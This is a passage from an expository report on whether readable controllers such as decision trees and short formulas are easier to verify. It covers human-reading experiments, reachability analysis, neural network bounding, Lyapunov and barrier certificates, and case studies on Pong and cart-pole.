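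Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly whether the rule was shown as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree, although they preferred the text. Unfamiliar symbols were therefore probably not the main difficulty. The 13 participants who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, tended to score somewhat higher. However, they were very confident in their answers, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

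The setting was artificial in ways that could have lowered the scores. The task was new to everyone, most participants had little background in logic, and a mistake cost them less than a dollar. Unlike working inspectors, they also had no experience of how often such rules turn out to be valid. Siu and colleagues do not treat 45 percent as an estimate of how professionals would perform. But the rules had at most 49 symbols and the opponents stood still, so most real robots would need harder rules.

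### Practice with examples

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested whether people do better if they work through examples. The game was close to the one in the formula above. The task was to reach a goal within 30 steps and stay more than one square away from stationary opponents. Each participant judged ten rules as valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50 percent.

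One group only had to read the rules and answer. A second group had to draw three winning paths before approving a rule, or one losing path before rejecting it. A third group did the same, and a program checked whether each path obeyed the rule. The accuracy and time figures exclude people who gave up.

| Group | Participants | Gave up | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
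| Reading only | 17 | 4 | 62% ± 13 | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 18 | 3 | 66% ± 16 | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% ± 16 | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy in the second experiment was 65 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups did better than chance, but the differences between them were not statistically significant, even though drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent. The rise from 45 percent in the first experiment does not show that people had improved, because the second experiment offered two answers instead of three. Participants beat random guessing by 12 points in the first experiment and 15 in the second.

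Drawing examples may even have reinforced some mistakes. When a rule was invalid, participants were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it if they answered wrongly than if they answered correctly. People could find three winning paths under a rule that also allowed losses. If an agent can move in four directions, there are 4³⁰, or about a billion billion, sequences of 30 moves, and three of them provide very little information about the rest. One participant described the more promising method of imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and asking whether the rule would prevent it.

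The experiment had about 15 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a useful benefit, such as a gain of ten points. The training also lasted a single session, while much of the evidence for this way of teaching comes from courses of a semester or more. Few participants knew formal methods well. Leaving out the eight people who gave up probably raised the averages.

### Misreading the rule itself

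Readers sometimes make errors before they consider any paths, because they misunderstand the formula. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied this in linear temporal logic, a relative of STL that orders events but does not measure time in numbers. They began after attending a talk on robot planning in which the speaker introduced the logic incorrectly, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

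Greenman and colleagues asked two groups of students on a logic course, and 29 researchers who had used the logic before, to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. When reading formulas, the two student groups made errors in 23 and 24 percent of answers and the researchers in 15 percent. Writing formulas was harder, with errors in 47 percent of the students' answers and 28 percent of the researchers'. These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary formulas, because Greenman and colleagues chose to reuse questions that had caused trouble in an earlier round.

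Many students misread "until". In this logic, "red until green" requires the green light to come on eventually, but nine of the 11 students in the last round showed signs of thinking that red could stay on forever. When students wrote formulas, their most common error was to leave out "always". Without it, "if the gap is short, brake" applies only to the first moment, and a car that ignores every later obstacle still satisfies it. A machine proof would not catch this mistake, since it checks the formula as written.

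Greenman and colleagues also asked people whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. People did much better at this than at judging all possible sequences in the capture-the-flag experiment. But when Siu and colleagues re-analysed the answers, they again found signs that people had more trouble recognising a violation than a match.

### Noticing that a clear model is wrong

A reader may understand a model well and still fail to notice its mistakes. The largest experiments on this, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), had 3,800 participants and used a formula for apartment prices instead of a controller. All participants saw the same apartments and predicted prices. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants saw either its full calculation or only its result.

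People who saw the full calculation with two facts predicted the formula's output best. However, they were no more likely than other participants to follow the formula when it was right, even though doing so would have improved their own estimates.

A formula for pricing apartments added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the calculation corrected this price less than those who saw only the result. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices.

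Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd apartment. Two later experiments fit this explanation. In one, participants estimated every price before they saw the formula, and those who then saw the calculation corrected the formula's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, a note identified the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the calculation essentially disappeared.

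The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, so the results may not apply to engineers who inspect controllers for a living. The results do suggest a simple precaution. Before inspectors read a controller's rule, they can write down what the controller should do in a list of unusual situations.

### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

People have also found a fault by reading a controller whose good scores had given no sign of it. In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots that choose actions in stages. The first stage lists the objects on the screen and their positions. The second calculates relations between them, such as vertical distance. A decision tree, which the researchers copied from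 a small network using VIPER, then chooses the action from these named quantities.

When the researchers followed the tree's path for one moment of play, they found that it compared the height of the agent's paddle with the height of the opponent's and made little use of the ball's position. They then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 99 percent, so copying the opponent worked almost as well as watching the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the opponent's paddle the more reliable signal.

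To test this, they made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play. Ordinary neural networks trained on the same game failed in the same way, although their saliency maps had looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles. The researchers then removed the opponent from the SCoBot's inputs and retrained it. The new agent could play both versions of the game.

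More testing of the original game would not have revealed this fault, because the opponent always followed the ball. The researchers first had to suspect that the opponent mattered, and the tree gave them a reason to.

The conditions were favourable, however, because the object positions came almost without error from the game's memory, every quantity had a name, and the people reading the tree had designed it. Delfosse and colleagues did not test whether other readers would have spotted the problem. Their second example, from the game Kangaroo, is weaker evidence for reading because anyone watching the game could have seen the problem. A mother is supposed to climb up and rescue her joey, but agents stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys because this earned more points.

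### What readers catch and what they miss

Reading a controller works best for finding that it relies on the wrong input. In Pong, reading one path through the decision tree was enough to raise this suspicion, because a test used the opponent's paddle where a reader would expect the ball. The reader needs some knowledge of the plant and inputs with meaningful names, since the same fault would have stayed hidden if the test had been on "feature 12".

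Readers should also be able to find a missing case in a short rule by taking a list of situations and looking for the branch that handles each one. For example, they could see that a braking rule has no branch for a vehicle that is already stationary. None of these experiments tested this directly, but the apartment study suggests that readers need the list. The price formula ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, yet people who could see every term tended to overlook the problem until someone drew their attention to the odd apartment.

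Readers do badly when a rule's fault lies in its consequences over many steps. No single line of the rule is wrong, so they have to search a huge number of possible paths for one that ends badly, though they habitually look for one that ends well. The best group in the temporal-logic experiments still misjudged a third of the rules, even in a small world where only the agent moved. Similarly, the Pong researchers could see from the tree that the agent was following the wrong paddle, but they had to hide the opponent and play the game to find out how much this would harm the agent's performance.

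## How safe behaviour is proved

A proof of safety has to cover every possible outcome, and engineers have two main ways to do this for a closed loop. In reachability analysis, they calculate all the states the plant could enter and check that none is unsafe. They can instead find a certificate, a function of the state whose properties rule out unsafe behaviour, without following the plant step by step.

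### Following every state at once

The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can enter from given starting states. To calculate it, a program applies the controller and the plant to the whole set of starting states, which gives the set of possible next states. It repeats this on each new set for as many steps as the specification covers. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe for that many steps.

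Suppose the state is a single number x, which has to stay between −1 and 1, and the controller has two lines:

- If x is above 0, push by −0.5.
- Otherwise, push by +0.5.

The plant multiplies x by a and adds the push u, so the next state is x′ = ax + u.

If a is 1.1, a state above 0 and up to 1 moves to 1.1x − 0.5, which lies between −0.5 and 0.6. A state from −1 to 0 moves to 1.1x + 0.5, which lies between −0.6 and 0.5. Every safe state therefore moves to a state between −0.6 and 0.6, which is also safe. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so checking one step proves safety for all time. Engineers call a set of states that the system can never leave an invariant set.

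If a is 1.6, the state x = 1 moves to 1.1, then 1.26, then 1.516, because the push is too weak to offset the growth. The same two-line controller is therefore safe in one plant and unsafe in the other. The state x = 1 moves to a − 0.5, so the whole safe region is invariant only if a is at most 1.5.

Safety also depends on where the system starts. When a is 1.6, a state of 5/6, or about 0.833, stays where it is, and a state closer to zero never gets farther from zero than that. A system that starts at 0.8 is therefore safe forever, while one that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.94 and then to 1.004.

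### Why an unsafe verdict may be an artefact

For most plants and neural controllers, calculating the exact reachable set is impractical. Programs instead calculate a larger, simpler set called an over-approximation, such as a box with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. The box contains every state the plant can reach and usually some that it cannot. If the box avoids the unsafe region, this proves that the plant cannot enter that region. An overlap is inconclusive, because the plant may be unable to reach any of the unsafe states in the box.

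A program could make this mistake even with the two-line controller and a at 1.1 if it bounded the state and the push separately, ignoring how the push depends on the state. With x between −1 and 1 and the push between −0.5 and 0.5, it would calculate that 1.1x + u lies between −1.6 and 1.6. But reaching 1.6 would require a push of +0.5 when x is 1, and the controller always pushes by −0.5 there. If the program handles positive and negative states as separate cases, it gets the correct limits of −0.6 and 0.6.

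The excess also grows with each step, because each box is the starting set for the next. If x starts within 0.1 of zero, the careless program calculates a limit of 0.61 after one step and 1.171 after two, although x never gets further than 0.5 from zero. This growth is one reason reachability proofs often cover only a limited number of steps. It is also why the failure to prove 200 safe steps for cart-pole, described at the start, did not settle whether the pole would ever fall.

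The way a formula is written can determine whether a proof succeeds. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) needed to show that a certain quantity is never positive. They wrote it in two equivalent ways. For the same ranges of inputs, one version gave limits of −5.75 and 1.5, while the other gave −5 and 0, which is enough for the proof. The first version repeats some variables more often, and the program that computes the limits treats each appearance as if it could vary independently. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, a program that does not simplify x − x will bound it between −1 and 1, although it is always zero.

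### Bounding a neural network

Neural controllers are harder to verify because the program must bound the network's output for a whole range of inputs. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, does this. It treats the controller and the plant as one long chain of simple operations and calculates limits that are guaranteed to contain the result.

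A small network can imitate the two-line controller. Its neurons use the function ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

u = 0.5 − ReLU(10x + 0.5) + ReLU(10x − 0.5).

The output is 0.5 if x is below −0.05 and −0.5 if x is above 0.05, and it falls steeply in between. When a is 1.1, the next state again lies between −0.6 and 0.6 for every x in the safe region.

The simplest way to bound the network is interval bound propagation, which passes lower and upper limits forward through each operation. If x lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 10.5 and the second between 0 and 9.5. The resulting limits are −10 and 10 for the push, and −11.1 and 11.1 for the next state. These limits are correct but too wide to be useful, because the method allows one neuron to be at its highest while the other is at its lowest, although both depend on the same x.

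Alpha-beta-CROWN preserves more of this connection by using straight lines instead of fixed limits. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between ℓ, which is negative, and r, which is positive. Its output is then never above the line

r(z − ℓ) / (r − ℓ)

and never below αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The tool starts at the final result and works backwards, replacing each neuron with one of its lines, until the bound depends only on x. Terms that contain x can then cancel. In the example, the best choice of α narrows the limits to about −5 and 5, which is still too wide.

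The tool therefore splits the range and bounds each part separately, a method called branch and bound. Take the half where x runs from 0 to 1. The first neuron's input is always positive here, so its output is exactly 10x + 0.5. The second neuron's input runs from −0.5 to 9.5, and the upper line for its output simplifies to 9.5x. The push is then at most

0.5 − (10x + 0.5) + 9.5x = −0.5x,

so the next state is at most 1.1x − 0.5x = 0.6x, which never exceeds 0.6. Similar calculations give a lower limit of −0.5 for this half, and limits of −0.6 and 0.5 for the other. After a single split, the tool has a proof that the network keeps x within the safe region forever.

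Interval bounds would need many more pieces. For the right half alone they still give −10 and 10.6, and they become narrow enough only after a split into about 25 equal pieces. That is easy with one state variable, but splitting each variable into 25 would produce 390,625 boxes with four variables, as in cart-pole, and about 95 trillion with ten. Tighter bounds for each box therefore let engineers handle much larger systems. Alpha-beta-CROWN also processes tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It usually splits the variable that seems to affect the bound most. It estimates this effect by multiplying the width of the variable's range by its slope in the linear bound.

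In a typical run, the tool first searches for a state that violates the condition. If it finds one, it stops with the verdict "falsified". Otherwise it bounds the whole range once, then begins to split it into pieces. It gives the verdict "verified" when every piece passes, and "unknown" if it runs out of time. A "falsified" verdict from this tool comes with an actual state that breaks the condition, so it can't be a result of loose bounds. An "unknown" verdict may mean only that the bounds were too loose or the time limit too short.

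### What certificates prove

A certificate replaces the sequence of reachable sets with conditions on a single step. The two main kinds are Lyapunov functions, which prove that the state settles at a target, and barrier functions, which prove that it never becomes unsafe.

A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number that behaves like energy. For a controller that acts in steps, it has to satisfy three conditions:

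- V is zero at the target state.
- V is positive at every other state.
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), where κ is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1. This means V falls by at least the fraction κ at every step.

If κ is 0.1, V is below 1 percent of its starting value after 44 steps. The controller from the start of the report, which subtracts half of x at every step, has a simple Lyapunov function, V(x) = x². With a at 1.2, the next state is 0.7x, so V falls by 51 percent at each step. With a at 1.6, the next state is 1.1x and V rises by 21 percent at each step, so the proof fails for this plant, which is in fact unstable.

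Many systems settle only if they start close enough to the target. For these systems, the proof must also show that the state cannot leave the region where V is known to fall. Li and colleagues choose a box around the target and a level ρ. For every state in the box where V is below ρ, the tool checks that V falls and that the next state is still in the box. If both checks pass, every path that starts among these states stays among them and leads to the target.

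A barrier function B separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, use the following conditions for a controller that acts in steps, though some other papers reverse the signs:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≥ 0, then B(x′) ≥ 0.

The system starts where B is at least zero and can never reach a state where B is negative, so it stays safe. In continuous time, the third condition instead requires B to be increasing wherever it equals zero, so that the state turns back at the boundary.

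For the two-line controller with a at 1.1, B(x) = 1 − x² is a barrier function. Every safe state moves to within 0.6 of zero, where B is at least 0.64. However, this controller has no Lyapunov function for the target x = 0, because x does not settle there. From exactly zero, x moves to 0.5 and then keeps moving within the safe region. A barrier function therefore does not prove that a system settles at its target. A car that weaves within its lane but never leaves it would satisfy only the barrier conditions.

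### Learning and repairing a certificate

For a complicated plant, finding a suitable function is hard, so researchers often train a neural network to be the certificate. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, describe the usual procedure, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. A program samples states and calculates where the plant moves from each one.
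2. A learner trains a candidate function, with a penalty for each sampled state that breaks one of the conditions.
3. A verifier searches the whole state space for a violation.
4. If it finds one, the program adds that state to the samples and returns to step 2. If it proves that none exists, the candidate is a certificate.

For the two-line controller with a = 1.6 and starting states between −0.5 and 0.5, the learner might first propose B(x) = 1 − x². The verifier finds that B is 0 at x = 1 but −0.21 at the next state, 1.1. With this counterexample among its samples, the learner might next propose B(x) = 0.64 − x², which is at least zero only when x is between −0.8 and 0.8. From any state in that range, the next state is at most 0.78 from zero, so the third condition holds. B is also positive at every starting state and negative at every unsafe one, so it proves that the system stays safe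 forever from these starting states.

The first candidate failed even though the system was safe, because the system can never reach the counterexample at x = 1 from these starts. A violated condition shows only that the function is not a valid certificate, and the controller may still be safe. Showing that the controller is unsafe requires finding a path from a permitted start to an unsafe state.

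The loop may also run forever, since each new candidate can fail somewhere else. Wooding and colleagues make the search easier with a weaker condition that allows B to fall temporarily. B may drop by up to ε in one step, as long as it is no lower after k steps than it was before them. B must then be below −(k − 1)ε at every unsafe state, so that the system cannot reach one during a temporary drop.

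Another approach is to use the verifier's bounds during training. Alpha-beta-CROWN calculates its bounds with ordinary arithmetic, so a training program can work out how a small change to the network would affect them. It can then improve the worst case over a whole box of states instead of correcting one counterexample at a time. Li and colleagues report that, for a simulated drone flying in two dimensions, a model trained this way took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

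### Exact and approximate checks

The verifier is often an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas. Engineers use it to search for a state that violates the certificate's conditions. If the solver returns "unsat", no such state exists and the conditions hold everywhere. If it returns "sat", it has found a counterexample.

Some formulas, such as those with sines and cosines, are too hard for many exact solvers. The solver dReal handles them by allowing a small tolerance δ. An "unsat" result still proves that the formula has no solution, but a "δ-sat" result means only that a slightly weakened version of the formula has one. Suppose V(x) = x² falls by 0.51x² at each step, and δ is 0.001. Within about 0.044 of zero, the fall is smaller than δ, and the solver cannot distinguish it from no fall at all. It may therefore return "δ-sat" even though V falls at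 every state except zero.

Researchers have often avoided this difficulty by leaving out a small area around the target, or by accepting answers within the tolerance. Cao and colleagues found that five earlier methods had certified 19 of 51 test systems under their own conditions, but only 11 of the 19 certificates passed a check of the exact conditions. Of the other eight, four had relied on "δ-sat" answers and four failed when checked again. A safe verdict therefore proves only the condition that the tool checked.

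### What can be proved in 2026

The difficulty of a proof depends heavily on the plant's structure as well as its size. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the annual ARCH-COMP competition, where tool builders compare their programs on neural controllers. If the plant has no special structure, a proof that handles about ten state variables is already an achievement.

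Harapanahalli and colleagues reached that size with a simulated drone. They trained its neural controller together with a certificate of contraction, a guarantee that any two flight paths move closer together over time. This means a drone slightly off its planned path returns to it. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer, and the guarantee covers tilts of up to 22.5 degrees in roll and pitch. A direct check would have needed 2¹⁰⁰ cases for each part of the region, but a mathematical shortcut reduced that number to 1,024.

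However, the guarantee applies only while the drone stays inside the region, and the proof does not show that it will. In simulation, some flights left the region, although the controller brought them back. The researchers leave both the missing proof and limits on the strength of the controller's actions for future work.

Proofs can cover much larger systems if the plant is monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any part of the next state. Many traffic models have this property, because adding cars to one road now does not reduce the number on any road later. For a box of states, a program then needs to check only the corner where every variable is lowest and the corner where every variable is highest, because all other outcomes lie between the outcomes from those two. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026)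 used this to find barrier functions for very large simulated systems. The certificates cover all future time, and some runs also trained a controller.

| Plant | State variables | Simulator queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal populations | 2,000 | 2,301 | 1 minute |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Oscillators linked like a power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |
| Protein production in a cell | 1,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |

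Two earlier methods that did not use monotonicity certified the population model when it had two variables, but ran out of time or memory when it had three or more.

The method also requires that if a state is unsafe, every state with higher values is unsafe too. This is true of a limit on traffic density, but not of a car that has to stay between two lane markings. Also, some closed loops are not monotone. With the two-line controller and a at 1.1, for example, raising x from 0 to 0.1 lowers the next state from 0.5 to −0.39. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can form part of a larger monotone one, but the systems in their experiments were already monotone.

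Groups of robots or vehicles also have a useful structure, because each member reacts mainly to its neighbours. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) gives each member its own Lyapunov and barrier functions instead of using one pair for the whole group. The method can then reuse the certificates and controllers from a small group in a larger one with the same local structure.

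### Certificates proposed by language models

Language models have become good at guessing certificates, and a guess does not need to be trustworthy if a separate program checks it. In Cao and colleagues' system, published in October 2026, a language model proposes a formula for the certificate and, where needed, one for the controller. A program lists the conditions the formula must satisfy and tests them on a few thousand sampled states, which quickly eliminates many bad guesses. SMT solvers then try to prove each condition exactly. If they fail, the language model writes a proof for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The model has at most six rounds and 15 minutes for each proof, and it cannot change the statement it has to prove.

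One of the test systems had two state variables. It started within 0.6 of the centre of a plane and had to avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed

B = 1 − x₁² − x₂²,

which keeps the system inside a circle of radius 1 around the centre. Solvers proved three of the four conditions. The last, that B rises everywhere on the circle, contained a cosine, and the solver ran out of time after 30 seconds. The model's first two Lean proofs contained errors, which the checker reported. The third proved that B rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

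The full system proved 81 of 105 test problems in about two and a half hours. It proved 57 with solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone. The solvers were much faster on polynomials, but Lean could handle many formulas that the solvers could not. At least one of the five earlier methods could attempt 51 of the problems. The new system proved 40 of those, but failed to prove two that the earlier methods solved.

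Most of these problems are small, and only 25 of the 105 have five or more state variables. The system proved eight of 14 new problems built to be larger and more tightly coupled. It also works with plants whose equations are known and with controllers that are short formulas, so its success does not yet extend to large neural networks that steer from camera images.

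## Whether readable controllers are safer or easier to prove safe

Language models can help certify controllers written as short formulas, which people can also read. This suggests that readable controllers are easier to prove safe, and perhaps safer too.

Whether a readable controller is safer and whether it is easier to prove safe are separate questions. Safety depends on the actions a controller takes, so two controllers that take the same action in every state are equally safe, but one can be easier to prove safe than the other. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts networks into decision trees that compute the same function, then verifies the trees in the closed loop, which may be faster than verifying the networks directly.

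### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* makes the best-known case for readable models. An explanation can't match a black box everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and its readers don't know which ones. It may also name the wrong inputs. For example, a rule based on race can closely copy a model of reoffending that uses only age and criminal history, because these are correlated with race. When something goes wrong, engineers have to debug both the black box and the model that explains it.

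For problems whose inputs have natural meanings, Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models perform worse. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on the same data. Reading the models helped the team correct the data and find false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. In criminal justice, a three-rule model using age and past crimes predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of 130-entry forms will contain at least one error.

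Much of this also applies to controllers. The tree that ran the power grid and the network it copied relied on different inputs, which is the mismatch Rudin warns about. An engineer who deploys a readable rule can check the rule itself rather than an approximation of it.

But Rudin's examples are models that make predictions, not controllers that steer a plant over time. She argues that readable models are easier to check and correct, but someone still has to check them. For a controller, that includes working out what happens over many steps, which readers in the temporal-logic experiments did badly.

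### Why one decision is quick to check

A program can do some of that work, and Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER's trees to make this possible. A tree that tests one input at a time divides the possible states into boxes, one for each leaf, and assigns each box a single action. To find how far the inputs can shift before the action changes, a program only has to find the nearest box with a different action.

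Bastani and colleagues did this for their 769-node Pong tree at five states, taking just under 2.9 seconds for each. They also tested a neural network trained for the same game, using Reluplex, then a leading verification tool. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The tree's results were also much more precise. Verification took longer for a larger tree, with the 7,967-node tree from plain DAgger requiring 36 to 40 seconds per state.

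Paleja and colleagues showed that their trees can be verified in linear time, so the work grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. They suggest this could make safety guarantees possible.

Both results concern the controller alone, without its plant. A tree whose action is unaffected by small disturbances may still choose the wrong action. Bastani and colleagues studied this property for the real game mainly because they had no equations for the game's dynamics and so could not prove anything about the closed loop.

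### VIPER's proofs about the closed loop

They did have equations for a toy version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, and the ball always moves up or down by at least one unit per step. They set out to prove that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. This would mean the controller never loses, because the same argument applies again each time the ball returns.

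The solver found the exception described earlier, in which the paddle misses the ball. The researchers examined this case by hand and found a region where the tree took a clearly bad action. They added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there, and the solver then proved that the tree never loses. The solver also proved this for the original tree when the paddle was one unit longer. Each check took less than five seconds.

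This is good evidence for combining readable controllers with proofs. The solver found a fault that testing had missed, and people could see what to change. They could have added the same test in front of a neural network, but would then have had to verify the network too. The second repair changed only the plant, and the same tree that had been unsafe became safe with a different paddle.

VIPER's cart-pole proof was much weaker. It covered only the first ten steps, or a fifth of a second at the usual 50 steps per second. The solver took 1.5 seconds to prove that a tree with one test and two leaves would keep the pole up for that long from every permitted start. The proof also used a linear approximation of the equations of motion, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

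Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that the pole would settle upright. Neither the network nor the tree copied from it had this property, although both had perfect scores, because the score only requires the pole to stay up. So they trained another tree, with a linear formula in each leaf, to copy a standard control method that guarantees stability near the upright position. In 3.9 seconds, they found a Lyapunov function proving that, in an approximate model of the physics, the new tree settles the pole from any state in which all four values are within 0.03 of zero. This whole region falls within one leaf, so the proof is about a single linear formula, and engineers could analyse linear controllers long before anyone trained trees.

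### Near-perfect trees that drop the pole

König and colleagues tried to verify six cart-pole controllers, described at the start, all of which were decision trees. Three came from VIPER, with depths of 3, 9 and 10, and three from SYMPOL, with a depth of 7. Each had averaged at least 490 points out of 500 over 30 episodes. The verifier proved all six safe for ten steps but none for 200, and for one tree the proof stopped at step 27.

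For two of the trees, the researchers also found actual episodes that broke the limits before step 200. One was the depth-3 tree, even though it is very easy to read because it has at most eight leaves and needs at most three comparisons to choose an action.

The other was the tree of depth 10, which failed from only 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starts. The chance of failure in one episode is therefore about p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and the chance that 1,000 test episodes include a failure is

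1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00012,

or 0.012 percent. Only about one in 8,300 such tests would reveal the problem. A 95 percent chance of seeing it would take about 25 million episodes, and on a real cart, at four seconds for each 200-step episode, that is more than three years of continuous testing.

König and colleagues verified 21 VIPER trees whose maximum sizes ranged from 2 to 128 leaves. They proved none of them safe for 200 steps and found real failures in all but one. This is weaker evidence against trees than it seems, because only three had near-maximal scores and most of the others were not very good. The study shows that a small tree with an excellent score can be unsafe, but not that trees are less safe than neural networks, because it did not verify networks with similar scores.

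### Repairing a tree with counterexamples

König and colleagues then used the failed proofs to improve the trees. When the verifier finds a box of states that crosses a limit, their program, VESPA, traces the box back to an earlier region from which the tree could still change course. Half of the new training episodes start in such regions, and the rest start normally. The verifier checks the retrained tree, and the cycle repeats.

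This worked well on mountain car, a task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The specification required the car to reach the top within 200 steps from every permitted start. None of the 12 original trees met it. After at most five rounds of retraining, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that provably met it. The same procedure without the counterexamples succeeded in 46 of 60 runs, so ordinary retraining and rechecking were enough in most cases.

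On cart-pole, retraining with counterexamples raised the average number of proved steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with 85.2 without them. No run reached 200 proved steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average score also fell from 496 to 423, perhaps because the retraining episodes ended at step 200 while the score is measured over 500 steps.

This verifier's boxes are over-approximations, so an "unsafe" verdict can be wrong. This rarely happened on mountain car. In a separate check, 98.6 percent of the starting regions without a proof contained a real episode that missed the goal. The cart-pole verdicts were less clear. Dividing the part of the starting region that led to the first apparent failure into 16 pieces extended the proof in 16 of 21 cases, so the tree with only 27 proved steps may be safe for longer than that.

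The verifier used the fact that each leaf is a box with one action, and the training program used the verifier's output, so nobody had to read a tree.

### What makes a tree hard to verify

Checking a tree only at regular steps can also miss a failure between steps. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drone that is inside its safety corridor at every step but briefly leaves it between steps. The paper's method calculates all the states the plant passes through during each step, including those at the end.

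For one cart-pole tree, they proved that the pole stays within a fixed angle of vertical forever. The tree has five nodes, and Schilling and colleagues print it in full:

- If the pole's angle is at most −0.014, push left.
- Otherwise, if its angular velocity is at most −0.201, push left.
- Otherwise, push right.

A reader can see at once that the rule does not use the cart's position and therefore does not respond if the cart drifts towards the end of the track. The proof does not show this because it covers only the pole, so an engineer would want to read the rule as well as have the proof.

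A small decision tree can still be hard to verify. Schilling and colleagues found that the main difficulty was how often the set of reachable states crossed one of the tree's boundaries. At each crossing, the verifier has to split the set and follow every part separately. In the worst case, a tree with two leaves produces 2²⁰⁰ sets after 200 steps, or about 10⁶⁰, so checking a whole episode can be impossible even when checking one decision is quick.

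Networks have an advantage here because a typical network controller gives similar actions in similar states, so a small set of states tends to stay together. A tree can push left in one state and right in a neighbouring one. With the two-line controller from the previous section, a state just above zero and one just below it end up almost a full unit apart after one step.

Schilling and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every decision-tree controller, whether the control loop will ever become unsafe. This holds even if the plant's state just changes at whatever rate the controller outputs, because such a loop can carry out any computation that a computer can. The long-run behaviour can therefore be impossible to predict in general, even when each test in the tree is trivial to read. Algorithms do exist for a limited number of steps, but that problem is PSPACE-complete,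 so every known algorithm can take exponentially long.

Trees still did well on a harder practical example, a simulated drone with six state variables. Verifying a tree with 177 nodes took at most 6.5 minutes. Earlier researchers had verified the network that the tree was trained to imitate, but they had to divide the starting states into 16 parts, and each part took 10 to 59 minutes. The comparison favours the tree but is rough, because the two teams used different tools.

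### Structure without readability

If trees are often faster to verify, this could be because people can read them or because programs can exploit their structure. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, separate these explanations by studying ensembles, which add up the outputs of up to 30 trees with depths of up to 15. At the upper limits, a controller could have nearly a million leaves and would combine one leaf from every tree in each decision, so nobody could read it as a set of rules.

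The ensembles were nevertheless faster to verify than the networks they copied in all but one comparison, often by orders of magnitude. Some ensembles took seconds to verify, while the attempt on the corresponding network reached the 12-hour limit. The ensembles also performed about as well as the networks in most tasks. The tasks included planning the movement of aircraft parts and steering a small robot around obstacles.

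Much of the speed came from Veritas, a solver built for tree ensembles. General-purpose solvers were at least ten times slower except on the smallest problems. A controller's structure therefore speeds up verification when a solver is built to use it, whether or not a person can read the controller.

Still, a restriction that makes a model easier to read may also make it easier for a solver to handle. Rudin describes interpretable models as ones with a restricted form, and one of her examples is a model whose output can only rise as a certain input rises. The motorway proofs in the previous section relied on the same kind of restriction, applied to the whole closed loop. But some restrictions, such as those on the ensembles, help a solver without helping a reader.

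### Proving a network that nobody can read

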